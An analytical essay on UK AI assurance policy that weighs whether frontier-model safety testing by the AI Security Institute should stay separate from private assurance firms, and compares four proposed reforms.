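The best argument for keeping the two apart is that tests of frontier models are not ready to support a certificate. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Under the radar?* (2024) draws on interviews with 16 experts from developers, evaluation companies, universities and civil society groups, held between January and April 2024. It found no standard set of methods and no agreement on what "evaluation" meant. Small changes to a prompt could change a result, and a developer could train its model on the test questions.

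The researchers found evaluations most practical at the time for exploring what risks a model might pose, less practical for investigating a specific concern, and least practical for deciding whether a company may release a model. A safety certificate would be used for that last purpose. The interviews are now more than two years old, but the AI Security Institute was still publishing guidance on gaps in frontier evaluation in October 2026.

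One reply is that the division slows the development of standards. In 2025 ICAEW, the professional body for chartered accountants, quoted an expert named Thomas in *Assuring AI foundation models key challenges*. Thomas said that standards bodies had worked on trustworthy AI for a decade without really engaging with foundation models, while national safety institutes had been working out how to evaluate them. Unless the institutes' findings reach the standards bodies, private assurers will have no standards to certify these models against.

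Experts interviewed for *Under the radar?* also pointed out that the car, aircraft and medicine industries improved their tests over time as they learned how results related to real harm. AI tests for common failures, such as bad medical advice, could improve in the same way. This is harder for catastrophic risks, because nobody can check a test for biological weapons risk against a record of past attacks.

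A second argument is that a certificate could give false confidence, as CDEI warned in 2021. New York City's law on bias audits of automated hiring tools shows how this can happen. For the Ada Lovelace Institute's *Code & conduct* (2024), researchers from the institute and the American organisation Data & Society interviewed 17 auditors and other experts about the law. The researchers could find only about 20 employers in the city that had completed and published an audit.

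The law applies to tools that "substantially assist" hiring decisions, so employers could argue that theirs did not. It also required them to publish a bad result but let them keep using the tool. An applicant could therefore be rejected by a biased tool even after learning that an independent auditor had examined it. Auditors of frontier models do not even have an agreed measure like the selection rates that these audits compare.

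But the New York evidence counts against a weak law more than against private auditors. The law created a standard test, and auditors said it led some companies to manage AI more responsibly. The problem also goes beyond New York. Think Digital Partners' *Ada Lovelace Institute calls for stronger measurement of public sector AI governance* (2026) reports limited evidence on how well current assurance works in Britain's public sector.

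People can also have false confidence in a model that has no certificate. A hospital manager who hears that the AI Security Institute tested a model may assume the model passed. A dated statement of what the testers examined and tried would be less misleading.

A further reason to keep the work inside government is that a detailed report on a weapons test could help an attacker. The Institute also keeps details of its methods confidential. *Under the radar?* recommends that governments consider this kind of secrecy, but warns that it makes the testers less accountable to the public.

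Government and private firms may be able to share the work. One government official described to Karner and colleagues a hope that, in defence, the government would set criteria and thresholds, pay outside firms to test against them, and then validate the results. This was not an existing scheme. A similar arrangement could suit frontier models, because vetted firms could run the secret tests and publish only a short conclusion. The government would first have to set the thresholds, which it has not done.

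Private evaluators also have conflicts of interest. In *Under the radar?*, the Ada Lovelace Institute reports concerns that firms that rely on repeat business from developers might soften their findings. The field is so small that many evaluators have worked for most of the companies they might evaluate. One expert suggested making evaluators publish their plans before they start, so that a missing result would be obvious.

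A public body can have conflicts of interest too. The House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee wanted stronger safeguards against capture by technology companies at DSIT and the Institute. Donelan (2024), then Technology Secretary, replied that everyone who joined the Institute's research unit had to declare any conflicts. Those declarations cover individuals, but the Institute itself still needs developers' cooperation, which gives it a reason not to upset them. None of these critics accuses it of softening a result.

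### The case against the division

The most obvious weakness of the current arrangement is that the Institute depends on goodwill, as the 17-day interruption of 2026 showed. The House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee had called it naive to rely on voluntary agreements in the long term. It pointed to the crisis at OpenAI in November 2023, which showed that the people who make promises to a government can suddenly lose their jobs. The minister had told the committee that Britain had no safety testing agreements with Chinese companies.

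In early 2024, journalists reported that the Institute was struggling to get access to new models before release. *Under the radar?* quotes Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, who called pre-release testing "a nice idea but very difficult to implement". Anthropic later shared a model before release.

But private assurers would not solve this problem, because developers can refuse them access too. Under the voluntary approach, the Institute has tested over 30 models and its findings have led developers to change models before release, according to a minister's written answer reproduced by Parallel Parliament. Dependence on goodwill is therefore a reason to create a legal right of access, whoever does the testing. The Ada Lovelace Institute reached this conclusion in 2024, writing that voluntary agreements were "no substitute for legal mandates".

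Critics also doubt that one public body can handle all the testing. Witnesses told the Lords committee that regulators could not practically evaluate every model and every use. The committee thought accredited private auditors would give regulators more experts to call on.

However, there are few frontier developers and few people who can test their models. Some of the experts interviewed for *Under the radar?* worried that neither industry nor government had a large pool of talent to recruit from. If new firms hired their testers from the Institute, the total amount of testing in Britain would not increase. Cavanaugh and Camilleri want the Institute to take on a broader role, but they also warn it against overstretching its technical staff.

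More evaluators would help only if they made different mistakes. The Ada Lovelace Institute recommends several layers of protection, so that one layer catches what another misses. Suppose two evaluators each fail to spot one dangerous model in five. Both will miss only one in 25 if their mistakes are unrelated, but both could still miss one in five if they ask the same questions in the same way.

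Cavanaugh and Camilleri propose that assurance firms, public bodies and developers all use Inspect, the Institute's testing software. Shared software would lower costs for new firms and make results easier to compare, but firms would still need to write some of their own tests.

The argument most relevant to ordinary businesses is that they inherit risks from models nobody has certified. Zoë Webster of BT told the Lords committee that her company would be accountable for problems with a model even though "we have no idea what data it was trained on". Microsoft argued that developers could not deal with the risks of many products they would barely see.

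The government largely accepted the businesses' complaint. Donelan wrote that companies using AI might be "on the hook" for risks from training that they could not fully understand or reduce. She thought this might be discouraging companies from adopting AI. If so, the division works against the assurance programme's purpose, since a business can pay for an audit of its product and still be exposed to faults in the model.

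A certificate for the model would only partly help, because even small changes to a model or product can override its safety features. A change in liability law might do more. Professor John McDermid told the committee that aircraft manufacturers are ultimately liable for failures unless a customer has made a mistake, such as poor maintenance. He thought AI was not directly comparable, but he also thought it was too complex for liability to be passed to the user.

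The committee asked for a Law Commission review of liability. Donelan said the government was consulting legal experts and promised an update on developers' responsibilities by the end of 2024, but her party lost power that July. If developers had to pay for foreseeable faults, they would have a reason to buy independent tests. Liability would be a weaker incentive for catastrophic risks, since no company could pay for the damage.

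The last argument is that firms paid for ordinary audits never develop frontier skills. This is partly an inference, but the experience of the intelligence agencies supports it. The agencies do most assurance themselves, so outside firms get only small pieces of the work. Similarly, a firm that makes its money auditing hiring tools has no reason to employ a virologist. Kraprayoon and Anderson-Samways said that uncertainty about future rules, unclear technical priorities and weak demand were holding back investment in new assurance tools.

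But "never" is too strong, because developers already pay some specialists. Cavanaugh and Camilleri name Apollo Research and Faculty AI among the organisations that have grown up around the Institute and the Bletchley summit. They attribute 12,500 jobs to this group, but that figure comes from DSIT's count of the whole assurance market, most of it in companies that do other things. The number of frontier specialists must therefore be far smaller.

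### What would the proposals change?

Critics have proposed four kinds of reform, and most of them would combine two or more.

| Proposal | Main change | What the assurance documents would have to say |
|---|---|---|
| Mandatory assurance | Developers of the riskiest models must pass tests | Which models the duty covers, and what counts as a fail |
| Licensed private evaluators | Approved firms test models to official requirements | How a firm qualifies, and which tests it may run |
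| A statutory Institute | The Institute gains a legal right to examine models | What the Institute can require, and what its results mean for buyers |
| Seed funding | The government pays for new testing methods | Which frontier problems the money is for |

**Mandatory assurance** would change the documents most, because everything in the 2025 roadmap is voluntary. The House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee wanted compulsory safety tests for "high-risk high-impact" models, with powers to suspend a release, recall a model or order a website to take it down. It wanted these even though it thought the government had focused too narrowly on frontier safety and called concerns about existential risk exaggerated.

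The committee took catastrophic risk more seriously and, unlike DSIT, defined it in measurable terms, as more than 1,000 deaths in Britain and tens of billions of pounds in damage. It thought such a disaster unlikely within three years but could not rule one out. Even so, it kept part of the existing division between private assurance and frontier testing. It wanted the Institute to develop the compulsory tests, and separately recommended accredited standards and audits for large language models.

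Kraprayoon and Anderson-Samways proposed moving more slowly, with a three-year roadmap towards mandatory standards. The standards would draw on the government's October 2023 guide for frontier developers and apply only where risks were significant. Companies would have time to prepare, and assurance firms would know which skills to invest in. If DSIT had adopted the plan when it was published in July 2024, the first standards would be due in 2027.

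New York's experience suggests how such a law could fail. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Code & conduct* recommends clear definitions, standards for auditors, access to data, meaningful measures, real consequences and strong enforcement. Britain has few of these for frontier models. A law that made developers commission an audit without putting these in place could produce a lot of paperwork without making models much safer.

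The government has said that legislation is necessary, but should come later. Donelan repeated this in 2024, when she declined to "rush to regulate". According to SCL's *UK government publishes response to Science, Innovation and Technology Committee report* (2025), the next government also agreed that Britain needed an AI law and promised to consult on one shortly, but nearly two years later there was still no bill.

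Licensing private evaluators would be a smaller change. Cavanaugh and Camilleri want the Institute to help set requirements for firms that evaluate AI for sensitive uses, such as critical national infrastructure. UKAS could then certify firms that met the requirements, which would give government departments a list of suppliers. Certification might also help firms win private customers. Cavanaugh and Camilleri accept that ministers would have to widen the Institute's remit.

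DSIT objects to accrediting firms because their services vary too much, but this objection is weaker for a single speciality such as cyberattack testing. The roadmap would need an exception for frontier evaluators, and the portfolio would need a way to find them. A licence would not give a firm access to a model, however, which is why the Ada Lovelace Institute wants both certification schemes and compulsory access.

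**A statutory Institute** would require the fewest changes to the documents. DSIT could keep assigning frontier risks to the Institute, which would then have the legal means to examine them. The Lords committee asked for powers over dangerous models without deciding who should hold them. *Under the radar?* suggests giving national regulators the power to block releases.

A right to examine models is easier to justify than a power to block them. If the Institute could ban a model, developers might tell it less, and it would lose some of the informal cooperation its research relies on. Ministers have shown little sign of wanting such a change. Westminster Brief's *Superintelligent AI* (2026), a record of a Lords debate that January, still describes the Institute's role as helping the government identify and assess emerging risks.

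**Seed funding** needs no new law. Kraprayoon and Anderson-Samways asked for £10 million of grants from the Institute's budget, free computing power for researchers, and £50 million for prizes and similar payments that depend on success. They cited a NASA competition for lunar landers, in which $2 million of prizes attracted $20 million of investment. The proposed grants and prizes total more than five times the Innovation Fund.

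One suggested £10 million prize would reward a way for an auditor to verify facts about a model without seeing its secrets. For example, a developer might prove that its training data contained no sensitive information. The portfolio would not help anyone find such a method, because it collects techniques that already exist.

The order of these reforms matters more than the choice between them. Funding can start immediately, and DSIT could direct some of it to frontier testing without waiting for Parliament. Legal access to models should come next, because neither the Institute nor a licensed firm can examine a model without it. Compulsory pass marks should wait until the government has decided what level of risk is unacceptable and testers can measure that risk reasonably well.
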